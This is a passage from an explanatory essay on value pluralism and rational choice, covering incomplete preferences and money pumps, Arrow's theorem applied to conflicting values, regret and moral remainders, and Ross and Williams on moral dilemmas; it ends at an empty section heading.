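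Critics also say that the rule gradually completes her preferences. After she gives up A+ for music, she acts as if music were better than A, and each new refusal fills another gap. They are partly right, because a utility function that ranks music above both legal careers fits everything she has done. But if she had kept A+, a function that ranks it above music would have fitted just as well, and we could not have used any function to predict which she would do. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a more formal rule for people or machines with such gaps, designed so that they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

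Thornley's main argument is that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Writing on AI safety often attributes this result to "coherence theorems". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences an expected utility function can represent, but doesn't address losses. The Complete Class Theorem, from statistics, does concern strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The missing argument for completeness would have to come from money pumps, which rely on assumptions that one can reject.

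One commenter answered with a small theorem: if an agent has a definite price it would pay to move between any two situations, and nobody can make money by leading it through a circle of trades, then its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but objected to its name, since it rules out only cycles. The commenter acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap can compare every pair of situations. They agreed on most of the substance but still disagreed about whether writers had made a serious mistake or had merely left an assumption unstated.

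Completeness also matters to the rest of the case for expected utility, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for full transitivity, Independence and Continuity all rely on it. His argument against cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, does not, so someone who can't rank every pair of options still has a reason to avoid them.

### A committee that can't agree

Another way to avoid the two trades is to refuse any swap between unranked options. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza when she has pepperoni and mushroom when she has mushroom. She never pays to go in a circle, but no utility function over toppings describes her preferences. Wentworth compares her to a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and either can veto a change. He argues that a committee of this kind, in which each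 member has a utility function, can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options.

Wentworth originally thought that such a committee threw nothing away. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author argued that it does. They imagine two people who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
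| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and anchovy is unranked against either, just as music was unranked against the two legal careers. The first person vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are offered anchovy on 50 evenings when they have mushroom, and pepperoni on another 50 when they have anchovy. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom 50 times and anchovy 50 times. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy 50 times and pepperoni 50 times, which raises the first person's total utility from 150 to 200 and the second's from 200 to 250.

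If the offers are less evenly balanced, they can use chance. Suppose they start with mushroom 20 times and anchovy 80 times. The second person can agree to trade anchovy for pepperoni with probability 1/4, which would happen about 20 times. They then eat anchovy about 80 times, as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the other 20 evenings.

Once they have given up both vetoes, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, a complete ranking that a utility function can represent. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that people or systems with such gaps have a reason to fill them in advance. Their argument, which they present as a sketch, assumes that everyone has the same expectations about future offers.

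The sketch is more convincing for small, frequent choices like lunch than for the choice of a career. Someone who faces hundreds of small, unpredictable choices can gain by settling on a weight for each of her values and keeping to it. But someone who knows what offers are coming can plan ahead. If becoming a musician would lead to the better-paid legal job, the ordinary lawyer can take both steps without first deciding how good a career in music is. Even when a complete ranking is useful to someone, she may not have had one all along, since the two people in the example acquired theirs by making a deal.

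Someone can also have a definite preference between gambles while still being unable to rank their outcomes. Caspar Hare describes a choice between two gambles on the same coin toss, which we can adapt to careers. B+ is the musical career with a small raise.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B+ |
| Second gamble | B | A |

If the coin lands heads, she compares A+ with B, and if it lands tails, she compares B+ with A. Neither pair is ranked, so looking at each result separately gives her no reason to prefer the first gamble. But both gambles give her an even chance of law or music, and the first adds a raise whichever she gets. Hare thinks she should take the first gamble. The same conclusion follows if a set of utility functions represents her values, because every function in the set gives A+ more utility than A and B+ more than B, and so gives the first gamble the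 higher expected utility.

### Choosing when reasons run out

She still has to pick a career. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, she can't justify either career. A weaker standard, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, requires only that no alternative is better, and both careers meet it.

Raz accepts something like the weaker standard. As with his banana and pear, both careers are eligible, and she chooses between them by an act of will. On this view, a gap in the ranking isn't a defect in her thinking. If reasons always determined what to do, choosing would only mean detecting the answer, whereas gaps let people make choices that express who they are.

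Chang thinks this is too permissive when options are truly incomparable, because then no positive relation between them can justify the choice. Options on a par do have such a relation, so a person may choose either. A utility function cannot represent the difference between parity and incomparability, but for Chang that difference determines whether a choice can be rational.

Chang also gives the will a larger role than Raz does. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts such as the salary or the pleasure of playing in an orchestra, from reasons people create by committing themselves. When the given reasons leave two careers on a par, someone can commit to music and so give herself more reason to be a musician.

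If committing to an option can give someone more reason to choose it, commitment also stops the pump. When the dealer offers the ordinary legal career to a committed clarinettist, it is no longer on a par with her music career, because she now has more reason to stay. She can refuse it based on her current preferences, without considering what she turned down before. Gustafsson's objection to choices that depend on the past therefore doesn't apply, and his money pumps don't cover this case because they assume that preferences stay the same throughout. For careers, a less mysterious version of the idea may be enough. Nobody becomes a good clarinettist by switching back and forth between music and law, so the reasons for choosing music are also reasons to stick with it.

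Broome accepts that a decision can sometimes create value in this way but doubts that it always does. He suggests that by choosing music over the better-paid legal career, she also decides against any worse legal career. She can later change her mind without being irrational, even if she ends up worse off than she could have been, as long as she disowns her earlier decision. It would be puzzling for her to endorse both decisions at once.

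Broome's account covers some people whom Chang's leaves out. Someone who became a clarinettist only because the audition came before the law school deadline may never have committed herself to music. If she hasn't, she has created no new reason to stay in it, so on Chang's account the worse legal career is still on a par with music. Broome can still ask her whether she stands by her decision to turn down the better legal career.

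## Combining several values into one ranking

Someone who can't decide between law and music may still find it easy to rank them by one value at a time. Law pays better, for example, and music is more enjoyable. The difficulty is combining these rankings into one. Elections raise the same problem because they must combine many voters' rankings into one result, so economists and philosophers have applied the mathematics of voting to a single mind, treating each value as a voter.

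### Values that outvote one another

Suppose she is also considering teaching, and that she cares about pay, enjoyment and service, meaning how much good she does for others. Each value ranks the three careers:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Law | Teaching | Music |
| Enjoyment | Music | Law | Teaching |
| Service | Teaching | Music | Law |

An obvious way to combine the rankings is to prefer whichever career is better on more of the values, but the result is circular, even though each value ranks the careers consistently. Law beats teaching on pay and enjoyment, teaching beats music on pay and service, and music beats law on enjoyment and service. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

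No utility function can represent a cycle. Choosing by majority also makes the result depend on the order in which she compares the careers, because the one she leaves until last wins. If she compares law with teaching and then the winner with music, she becomes a musician, but if she starts with teaching and music, she becomes a lawyer.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for such cycles in people. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on two of the three qualities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

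Seventeen of the 62 students gave circular preferences, all in the direction that majority rule predicts. If the students had tossed a coin for each pair, about 15 would have produced cycles, but in both directions. The shared direction is therefore evidence that some students chose whichever partner was better on more qualities. The other 45 ranked the partners without a cycle, perhaps because they gave one quality more weight.

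May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. He also had theoretical arguments, but 17 students are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences.

Majority rule is also an odd way to combine values. It gives every voter the same influence, which is fair to people, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) point out in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that nobody owes values that fairness. If service matters to her much more than pay, she has no reason to give them equal weight. The cycle might therefore show only that she is using the wrong rule.

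### Arrow's theorem for values

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority rule. He considered every rule that turns several rankings into one and asked which of them meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions for people, and for values they become:

- *Any pattern.* The rule gives a result however the values rank the options. With ties, one value can rank three options in 13 ways, so three values can form 13³ = 2,197 patterns.
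- *A proper ranking.* The result is always complete and transitive.
- *Unanimity.* If every value ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence.* The overall order of A and B depends only on how each value orders those two, and not on where any other option comes.
- *No dictator.* No single value gets its way on every pair of options in every pattern.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and at least two values, no rule meets all five conditions.

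The proof starts with the group of all values and narrows it down to a single value, the dictator. A group of values *prevails* if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the overall ranking does too.

1. All the values together prevail, by unanimity.
2. If a group gets its way on one pair of options against all the other values, it prevails on every pair. Suppose pay alone puts law above teaching, and the overall ranking follows it. Now let every value rank teaching above music. Overall, law is above teaching and teaching is above music, so law is above music. Pay ranks law above music, but the other values could rank those two either way. By independence, pay therefore decides between law and music whatever the others favour. Similar steps extend this to every other pair.
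3. A prevailing group with two or more members contains a smaller prevailing group. Suppose pay and service prevail together, and the values rank the careers as in the table. Both put teaching above music, so the overall ranking does too. If it also puts law above music, pay has got its way against both other values. If it doesn't, music is at least as good as law, so teaching is above law, and service has got its way against both other values. By step 2, one of the two prevails alone. (For larger groups, let one part rank the careers as pay does, the other part as service does, and everything outside the group as enjoyment does.)
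4. Repeat step 3 until the group has one member. That value is a dictator.

Familiar rules all break at least one of the conditions. Majority rule can produce a cycle, so it doesn't always give a proper ranking. A lexicographic ordering, such as honesty first with kindness to break ties, makes honesty a dictator in Arrow's sense. Ranking one option above another only when it is no worse on any value avoids cycles and dictators, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair of careers in the table, so it doesn't always give a proper ranking either.

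The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, violates independence. Suppose there are four jobs, and each value gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, and so on. Pay ranks them A, B, C, D, while enjoyment and service both rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points to A's 10. Then the salaries for C and D rise above B's but stay below A's. B drops to last place on pay, and its total falls to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so A wins even though nothing about A or B has changed. One can defend the count by saying that the number of jobs between A and B indicates how much better A's pay is, but that number depends on which jobs are on the list.

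A subtler way out is to require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this adds give each member of some group of voters a veto. One option ranks above another if every member of the group prefers it, but cannot if any member prefers the other. Applied to values, this resembles the committee that Wentworth used to describe someone with unranked pizza toppings, and it has the same drawback of leaving many conflicts unsettled.

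### Whether values behave like voters

This matters for one person only if the conditions make sense for values. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the common assumption that individual choice is much easier than collective choice. On the usual view, a rational person's choices reveal underlying preferences, which a utility function can represent. But if she has to form those preferences from conflicting values, she may first face a problem like that of an electorate combining its voters' preferences.

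The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values, because the first condition makes no sense for them. An electoral system has to handle any pattern of votes because voters can change their minds, but a value's ranking of the same options can't change. If the white lie seems to rank above the painful truth on honesty, either we are no longer talking about honesty or somebody has changed what the two answers say. The facts about the options therefore fix a single pattern, so a rule doesn't need to handle the other 2,196.

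Hedden and Nebel (2024) give three replies in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. One is that a person often doesn't know how her options compare on each value, and wants a rule that will work whatever she finds out. Arrow gave the same reason for requiring a voting rule to handle every pattern of voters' preferences. Another is that real options are rarely described in full. "Becoming a teacher" remains an option if teachers' salaries double, although it may then rank differently on pay.

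Their third reply is that some versions of the theorem apply to a single pattern. These versions need enough options to cover every combination of scores on the different values, and a stronger condition called neutrality. If law compares with teaching on every value exactly as one holiday compares with another, neutrality requires the rule to rank both pairs the same way, whatever else is true of them.

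Hurley rejects neutrality too. She imagines a theory that values total welfare, equal welfare and equal resources. It maximises total welfare, except where that would leave someone below a minimum level of resources or a disabled person below a minimum level of welfare. Whether someone is below a minimum affects how much equality counts, even though it isn't one of the theory's three values. Hedden and Nebel answer that the number of people below the minimum may itself be a value that the list left out. They acknowledge that an added value may depend on the others. For example, once we know how pleasant and how meaningful a life is, we also know how well balanced it is. The three scores then can't vary freely, which violates an assumption of the single-pattern theorem.

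Hurley seems right about a choice that someone makes once, among options she fully understands. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent the woman in the example from ranking music first, law second and teaching third. Enjoyment ranks them the same way, but agreeing with one value once doesn't make that value a dictator. The theorem limits standing policies, which must cover choices she hasn't yet faced, and the first two replies have more force there.

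Even a standing policy may not need to handle every pattern. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. The possible answers to the friend with the bad novel may fit this description, since they run from blunt through tactful to false. Honesty ranks them in that order, and kindness ranks them in reverse. Suppose a third value, helping the friend to write better, puts the tactful answer first, the blunt one second and the lie last. Then the tactful answer beats each of the others by two to one, the blunt answer beats the lie, and there is no cycle.

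The three careers can't be arranged on such a line, because the middle option on a line is never anyone's last choice, and each career is the worst by one of the values. Single-peaked preferences arise when everyone judges the same feature, such as the temperature of porridge, and disagrees only about what level is best. A person with several values is often judging different features.

Fixing only some of the values' rankings doesn't help much. Hedden and Nebel cite a result for the case where one value's ranking never changes and the others can take any form. If the rest of Arrow's conditions hold, then for any three options, either the fixed value determines the order of at least two of them, or one of the other values determines the order of all three.

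### Asking how much better

Arrow's rules look only at the order in which each value puts the options. This leaves out something that people do consider. She might accept a slightly lower salary for work she enjoys far more, but a ranking treats a small difference and a large one alike. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 to let rules use scores. Suppose she scores the careers like this:

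| Career | Pay | Enjoyment | Service | Total | Total with pay doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 26 |
| Teaching | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Music | 0 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The totals rank music first, law second and teaching third. The values conflict exactly as before, but the cycle is gone because the totals are numbers, which can't form a cycle when ranked by size.

But as with honesty and kindness, the result depends on the scale she uses for each value. If she marks pay out of 20 instead of 10, as in the last column, music falls from first place to last. If the scores for pay measure only pay, a sensible rule should give the same ranking on either scale.

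Sen proved that no rule can avoid the impossibility by using more informative scores unless those scores are also comparable between voters, or in this case between values. On a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, like Celsius, we can rewrite scores of 10 and 4 as 1 and 0, and we can do the same to scores of 10 and 9. Two scores alone therefore show only which is higher. We could judge the size of the gap by comparing it with a third option's score, but independence requires the ranking of two options to depend only on their own scores. The scores then add no usable information to the rankings, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

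To avoid Arrow's impossibility result, she must be able to say that teaching beats law on service by more than law beats teaching on pay. If such comparisons are meaningful, weighted sums satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden add that the conditions don't determine the weights, so infinitely many weighted sums meet the conditions. They think this helps explain why it is often vague which of two things is better overall.

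Opponents of a common measure deny that such comparisons are meaningful. Hedden and Nebel agree on this point, although they believe in complete rankings. They say that comparing two people's welfare is at least comparing the same kind of thing, whereas comparing how courageous someone is with how honest she is seems nonsensical. Sen's solution is therefore more plausible for the problem he was working on than for conflicts between values. Monists can use it most easily, because they can express pay, enjoyment and service as amounts of one thing, but they don't have several ultimate values to combine.

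Values can be combined into one ranking without a common unit. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that voters grade the options with words like "excellent", "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and that the options be ranked by their middle grades. If law is excellent for pay, good for enjoyment and poor for service, its middle grade is "good". This rule never produces a cycle and meets the other conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd. It doesn't require anyone to say how much better "good" is than "acceptable", but "good" has to mean the same level for pay as for service. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters may have very different standards for awarding grades, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

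We can also multiply the scores if each value has a true zero, as length and weight do. The painful truth about the novel scored 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and the white lie scored 3 and 7. The products are 16 and 21, so the lie wins. If we mark honesty out of 100, they become 160 and 210, and the lie still wins, because changing the unit multiplies both products by the same number. But we still have to decide how much each value matters. If honesty matters more, we can square its score, which gives 8² × 2 = 128 for the truth and 3² × 7 = 63 for the lie. Choosing the power means deciding what percentage loss of kindness a given percentage gain in honesty is worth. Kindness also may not have a true zero, since people can be cruel.

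Hedden and Nebel prefer to question the requirement that rescaling one value's scores should never affect the ranking. Suppose someone comparing jobs doubles every score for pay. She may have started marking out of 20 instead of 10, which shouldn't change her ranking, or the gaps between the salaries may have doubled, which may well change it. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases. A rule that uses actual amounts, such as dollars, can treat $5,000 a year as making up for a particular loss of enjoyment, and converting the dollars to cents won't change the result. Such a rule can satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions.

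This removes the mathematical obstacle. It requires only that a job with an extra $5,000 and less enjoyment be as good overall as one without those changes, not that anyone say whether $5,000 is "more" than the lost enjoyment. An opponent such as Berlin can still deny that any sum would make the two jobs equally good, or that anything about money and enjoyment determines what the sum is. Hedden and Nebel defend only the possibility of an overall ranking. They don't propose a way to find the sum, and they leave the choice of rule to work on particular concepts.

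### Breaking a condition and losing something of value

The conditions in Arrow's theorem apply to rules for ranking options, so a rule that fails one violates a condition such as independence, not a value such as honesty. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every choice between conflicting values sacrifices one of them.

Whether a ranking method meets the theorem's conditions doesn't determine whether a choice sacrifices a value. If one career is best for pay, enjoyment and service, choosing it sacrifices none of the three, even if she uses the Borda count, which breaks independence. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. If she can only tell the friend the painful truth or the white lie, and the only values are honesty and kindness, majority rule produces a tie and meets all five conditions. Whichever answer she gives will still be less kind or less honest than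 the other.

Comparable scores don't remove the loss either. With the first set of totals, music is the best career and no condition fails, but it still pays less than law. Hedden and Muñoz note that someone can have something to regret about choosing an option even if it isn't worse overall. Whether the lower pay or the friend's hurt feelings would be a wrong is a moral question that Arrow's conditions don't address.

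## Whether every resolution of a conflict violates some value

Whichever answer the critic gives about the bad novel, it will serve honesty or kindness less well than the other answer would have. Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that however a person resolves a conflict between intrinsic values, she violates one of them. Arrow's theorem doesn't show this, but there is a more direct argument for it:

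1. Two intrinsic values favour options that exclude each other.
2. Outweighing a value does not cancel it.
3. A gain in one value does not make good a loss in another.
4. Therefore, whatever the person chooses, she violates some value.

Whether the argument works depends on what "violates" means. It has at least three meanings, which need different premises:

| Meaning of "violates" | If the critic tells the truth | Premises needed |
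|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | Another answer would have been kinder | 1 |
| Uncompensated loss | Nothing gained makes up for the lost kindness | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong | The critic fails in a duty of kindness that still binds | 1 and a stronger version of 2 |

When two values conflict, every option falls short on at least one of them by definition. If the truth is the most honest answer and a lie is the kindest, no answer is best on both values, and an evasive answer falls short on both. But the same is true of a choice between a cheap hotel and one near the beach, so a shortfall isn't worrying in itself.

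The conclusion that a loss is uncompensated depends on all three premises. If a friend releases someone from a promise, the promise no longer counts, and breaking it leaves nothing to make up for. Premise 2 denies that outweighing a value cancels it in this way. Bernard Williams supports this premise in *Ethical consistency* (1965), where he argues that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who finds out that a shop is shut stops believing that it is open, but someone who wants both to travel and to stay at home may still want to be at home after she has left.

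A shortfall in some value is a wrong only if the value imposes a duty and that duty remains binding even when something more important outweighs it. Proving a shortfall therefore doesn't prove that anyone did wrong, though the word "violates" makes the two easy to confuse.

### Five units for one person or ten for another

Philosophers have approached premise 3 mainly by asking when regret is rational. Williams and Stocker pointed out that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they are sure they chose correctly. They called what is left over a moral remainder, which can be a loss to regret or an obligation still to be met.

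Rational regret looks like evidence for pluralism. Someone who takes ten dollars instead of five has no reason to miss the five. Stocker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that if monism were true, "the better option lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser."

Thomas Hurka disputed this in an article that Hooker (1996) summarises. Suppose pleasure is the only good, and we can give five units of it to Ann or ten to Bob. We should give ten to Bob, but we can regret that Ann gets nothing. This differs from the money case because Bob's pleasure doesn't include Ann's. If we could give Ann either one pleasure or that pleasure plus another, and gave her both, we would have nothing to regret.

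Hurka bases this on the idea, in *Author Replies to Critics* (1996), that people should care about goods in proportion to how good they are. Ten units of pleasure deserve more concern than five, but the five still deserve some. After the choice, we should therefore be more pleased about Bob than sorry about Ann, but still a little sorry about Ann. Hurka thinks the same holds when one person gives up a smaller pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow, or a good philosophical discussion for the greater pleasure of eating bagels.

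Stocker (1996) agrees that regret about Ann is rational but denies that a monist can explain it. He argues that a difference in location isn't enough to make regret rational, because he can't see how anyone could rationally regret watching the film *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street instead of enjoying it exactly as much at one on 83rd Street. Ann and Bob matter separately in a way that the cinemas don't, and Stocker thinks that anyone who accepts this already recognises more than one value. A monist might reply that pleasure is the only good, but that her own child's pleasure counts for more when she decides what is right. In Stocker's view, this only moves the plurality from her list of goods to her rule for acting on them.

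Hurka replies that a theory is monist if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good. If we instead call a theory pluralist because it allows regret, then "only pluralists can explain regret" is true merely by definition.

McIntyre (1996) gives a more troublesome case for Hurka. A woman reads a novel by Edith Wharton because she correctly expects to enjoy it more than a book of Wharton's short stories. Afterwards she misses the particular pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. A monist can say that the stories would have given her a different pleasure, but has trouble explaining why that pleasure is worth missing if only the amount of pleasure matters. She could focus on the one respect in which the stories would have been better, but McIntyre calls this an error because it ignores part of what is relevant. Hurka answers that pluralists would be making the same error,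 since someone who chooses a great pleasure over a little knowledge, and then regrets missing the knowledge, is also focusing on one respect in which the other option was better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the loss in Hurka's main example isn't a moral loss. If pleasure is all that matters morally, then nothing of moral importance is missing when Bob gets more of it than Ann would have, even if we feel sorry for Ann. This seems right about a strict monist who cares only about the total. But the argument from regret to pluralism would still have to show that the regret people feel in such cases is moral regret.

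The more important point for premise 3 is that people can regret a loss even when something else has made up for it, so regret doesn't show that a loss is uncompensated. Hurka thinks that someone who chooses one holiday out of ten should feel a little regret about the other nine, yet the chosen holiday may be well worth giving up any of the others.

Part of the difficulty is that "make good" is ambiguous. It can mean restoring the overall level of value. In this sense, premise 3 is false of many ordinary conflicts, since a higher salary can make up for a longer commute. Pluralists can accept this too, because the square-root rule for pleasure and meaning treats both as ultimate values but lets a large enough gain in one offset a loss in the other. "Make good" can also mean giving back the thing that was lost. Premise 3 is then true of any two different goods, including salary and time, since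 a higher salary doesn't give back the time spent commuting. But the corresponding claim about Ann and Bob is also true in this sense, even though their pleasures are goods of the same kind.

So the claim that every conflict causes an uncompensated loss is either false or hardly stronger than the claim that it causes a shortfall. It is more plausible that some losses are too serious for any gain to restore the overall level. Berlin himself wrote only that every choice *may* entail an irreparable loss.

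### Promises that it is right to break

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), Ross imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then being able to prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thinks he should break it. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exceptions in favour of duties such as relieving distress, which Ross thinks gives the wrong answer here. Ross also rejects Moore's view that the only duty is to produce the most good, because if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce equal amounts of good, he has no doubt that he should keep the promise.

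Ross's solution is to distinguish a duty from a *prima facie* duty. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act, such as that it keeps a promise, that would make the act a duty if no other morally significant feature counted against it. He lists duties to keep promises and tell the truth, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favours, to distribute happiness according to merit, to help others, to improve oneself, and not to injure anyone. An act can fall under several of these. Missing the meeting to prevent an accident tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it helps people. Whether a person ought to do it depends on all the act's morally significant features taken together.

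Ross apologises for the term "prima facie duty" because it suggests a duty that turns out on closer inspection to be an illusion. But he thinks a promise really does count in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more. He also thinks that, strictly speaking, a prima facie duty isn't a kind of duty.

Ross therefore accepts premise 2 without concluding that the person who breaks the promise does wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports that he still thinks she should make it up to the friend in some way. This is a moral remainder in the sense of something still owed, but it need not mean that she did wrong. People usually apologise for wrongs, but Simon Blackburn points out that they also often make up for things when there was no wrong and not even a conflict. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda may still encourage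 Belinda and give her tips for next time.

A utility function can represent part of this remainder. Suppose that the person with the promise ranks her options like this:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Prevent the accident and apologise to the friend | 3 |
| Prevent the accident and say nothing | 2 |
| Keep the promise | 1 |

The ranking shows that the broken promise still affects what she should do next, because she prefers apologising to saying nothing. The numbers don't show why she prefers it, or that she would be right to feel regret. A function that depended only on whether the accident happened would assign the first two options the same value.

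Ross doesn't think a formula could settle such conflicts. He considers the general principles as self-evident as mathematical axioms, but he considers the judgement that one duty outweighs another in a particular case only a probable opinion. It is like a judgement about how beautiful a poem is on the whole, which nobody deduces from a list of its good and bad lines. On Ross's view, then, a person who resolves a conflict always risks doing wrong, but doesn't necessarily do wrong.

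### Two duties and a contradiction

To show that someone did wrong whatever she chose, we must show that she faced what philosophers call a genuine moral dilemma, in which a person ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Being unsure which duty is stronger isn't enough, because one may still be stronger.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but he was also his mother's only consolation. If this was a genuine dilemma, two widely accepted principles lead to a contradiction:

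1. He ought to join the Free French.
2. He ought to stay with his mother.
3. He can't do both.
4. If someone ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both. (Williams named this the agglomeration principle.)
5. If someone ought to do something, he can do it. (Philosophers abbreviate this to "ought implies can".)
6. From 1, 2 and 4, he ought to join and stay.
7. From 5 and 6, he can join and stay, which contradicts 3.

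The first three lines don't contradict one another. Even "he ought to stay" and "he ought not to stay" aren't strictly contradictory, since the negation of "he ought to stay" is "it is not the case that he ought to stay". To get a contradiction, we need additional principles about duty, and someone who believes in dilemmas has to reject at least one of those principles.

Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. On his view, the student ought to join the army and ought to stay with his mother, but it isn't true that he ought to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, because it rejects the principle in every case. If someone ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door, we surely want to conclude that she ought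 to do both. Beirlaen instead lets duties combine when the combination satisfies "ought implies can". The duties to feed the cat and lock the door then combine, but the student's duties don't, because he can't fulfill both.

Restricting agglomeration still leaves a second contradiction, which doesn't depend on that principle. If the student ought to join, and joining makes it impossible to stay, then it seems that he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, so staying is both required and forbidden. Williams's supporters must either accept that an act can be both or deny that people ought to do whatever their duties make necessary. Other cases give some support to the denial. A passer-by ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten, and can do so only if they have beaten him, but it doesn't follow that the robbers ought to have beaten him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,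 the principles behind this second contradiction are nevertheless harder to give up than agglomeration or "ought implies can".

Ruth Barcan Marcus was concerned mainly with the charge that a moral code that produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. For example, a defence lawyer must keep her clients' secrets and must also tell the court if a client lies under oath. The two rules are consistent in Marcus's sense because there could be a world in which clients never lie. According to Greenspan, Marcus also thought that such a code can guide action if it includes a further principle telling people to avoid getting into conflicts. On this view, people who do get into one are guilty whatever they do.

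Marcus's definition shows that the rules don't contradict one another, just as "honesty is good" and "kindness is good" don't. It doesn't remove the contradiction in the student's case, which arises in the actual world. Greenspan also doubts what Marcus says about guilt. A doctor who can save only one of two patients with equal need doesn't seem guilty for not saving the other.

Ross avoids the contradiction by treating the student's two duties as prima facie duties. "Ought", in the sense that the derivation needs, applies only to the stronger one. This keeps all the principles and requires the least change to logic. It is harder to apply when the two duties are equally strong. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Neither child has a stronger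 claim, and her duties to them come from the same rule against letting one's children die, so neither duty overrides the other.

Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually say that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other. Most people think the same way about a bystander who can reach only one of two drowning people, and nobody accuses him of doing wrong whichever he saves. This answer is harder to accept when morality normally forbids every option. Some philosophers think Sophie's choice is such a case, since she has to condemn one child to save the other.

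Sophie's case also shows that whether a choice involves a wrong is a separate question from whether there is more than one value, since the same value supports both of her options. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) makes the point with a theory whose only principle is that people must always keep their promises. Someone who has made two incompatible promises will break the principle whatever she does.

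### What guilt shows

Believers in dilemmas also appeal to how people feel afterwards. The student would feel guilty whether he left his mother or stayed out of the war, and the guilt would be appropriate in both cases. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

One reply is that the appropriate feeling may be regret rather than guilt. Suppose an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life and doesn't have enough anaesthetic. She will bitterly regret the pain she causes but needn't believe that she has done wrong. Regret can be as intense as guilt, so the strength of a feeling doesn't show which it is. Guilt differs from regret because it involves believing that one has done wrong, so we can't call the student's guilt appropriate without first assuming that he did wrong.

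People can also feel guilty when they clearly did nothing wrong. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill is driving carefully when a boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him coming. We would understand if Bill felt guilty, and might be disturbed if he announced that he had nothing to apologise for. His guilt reflects well on him, but it doesn't make him a wrongdoer. Lane (2025), in *Why unavoidable moral wrongdoing is impossible*, likewise grants that distress at one's own action can seem appropriate after the right choice.

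Fives (2024) finds a gap in Williams's account as well. Even if an obligation can conflict with other reasons, it still has to be explained why someone should feel regret for not acting on the reason that lost. Ross's account gives at least part of the explanation, because the losing reason still counts and may leave the person with something to make up for. This supports feeling regret and making amends, but it doesn't support feeling guilt.

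### Wrongs that nobody could avoid

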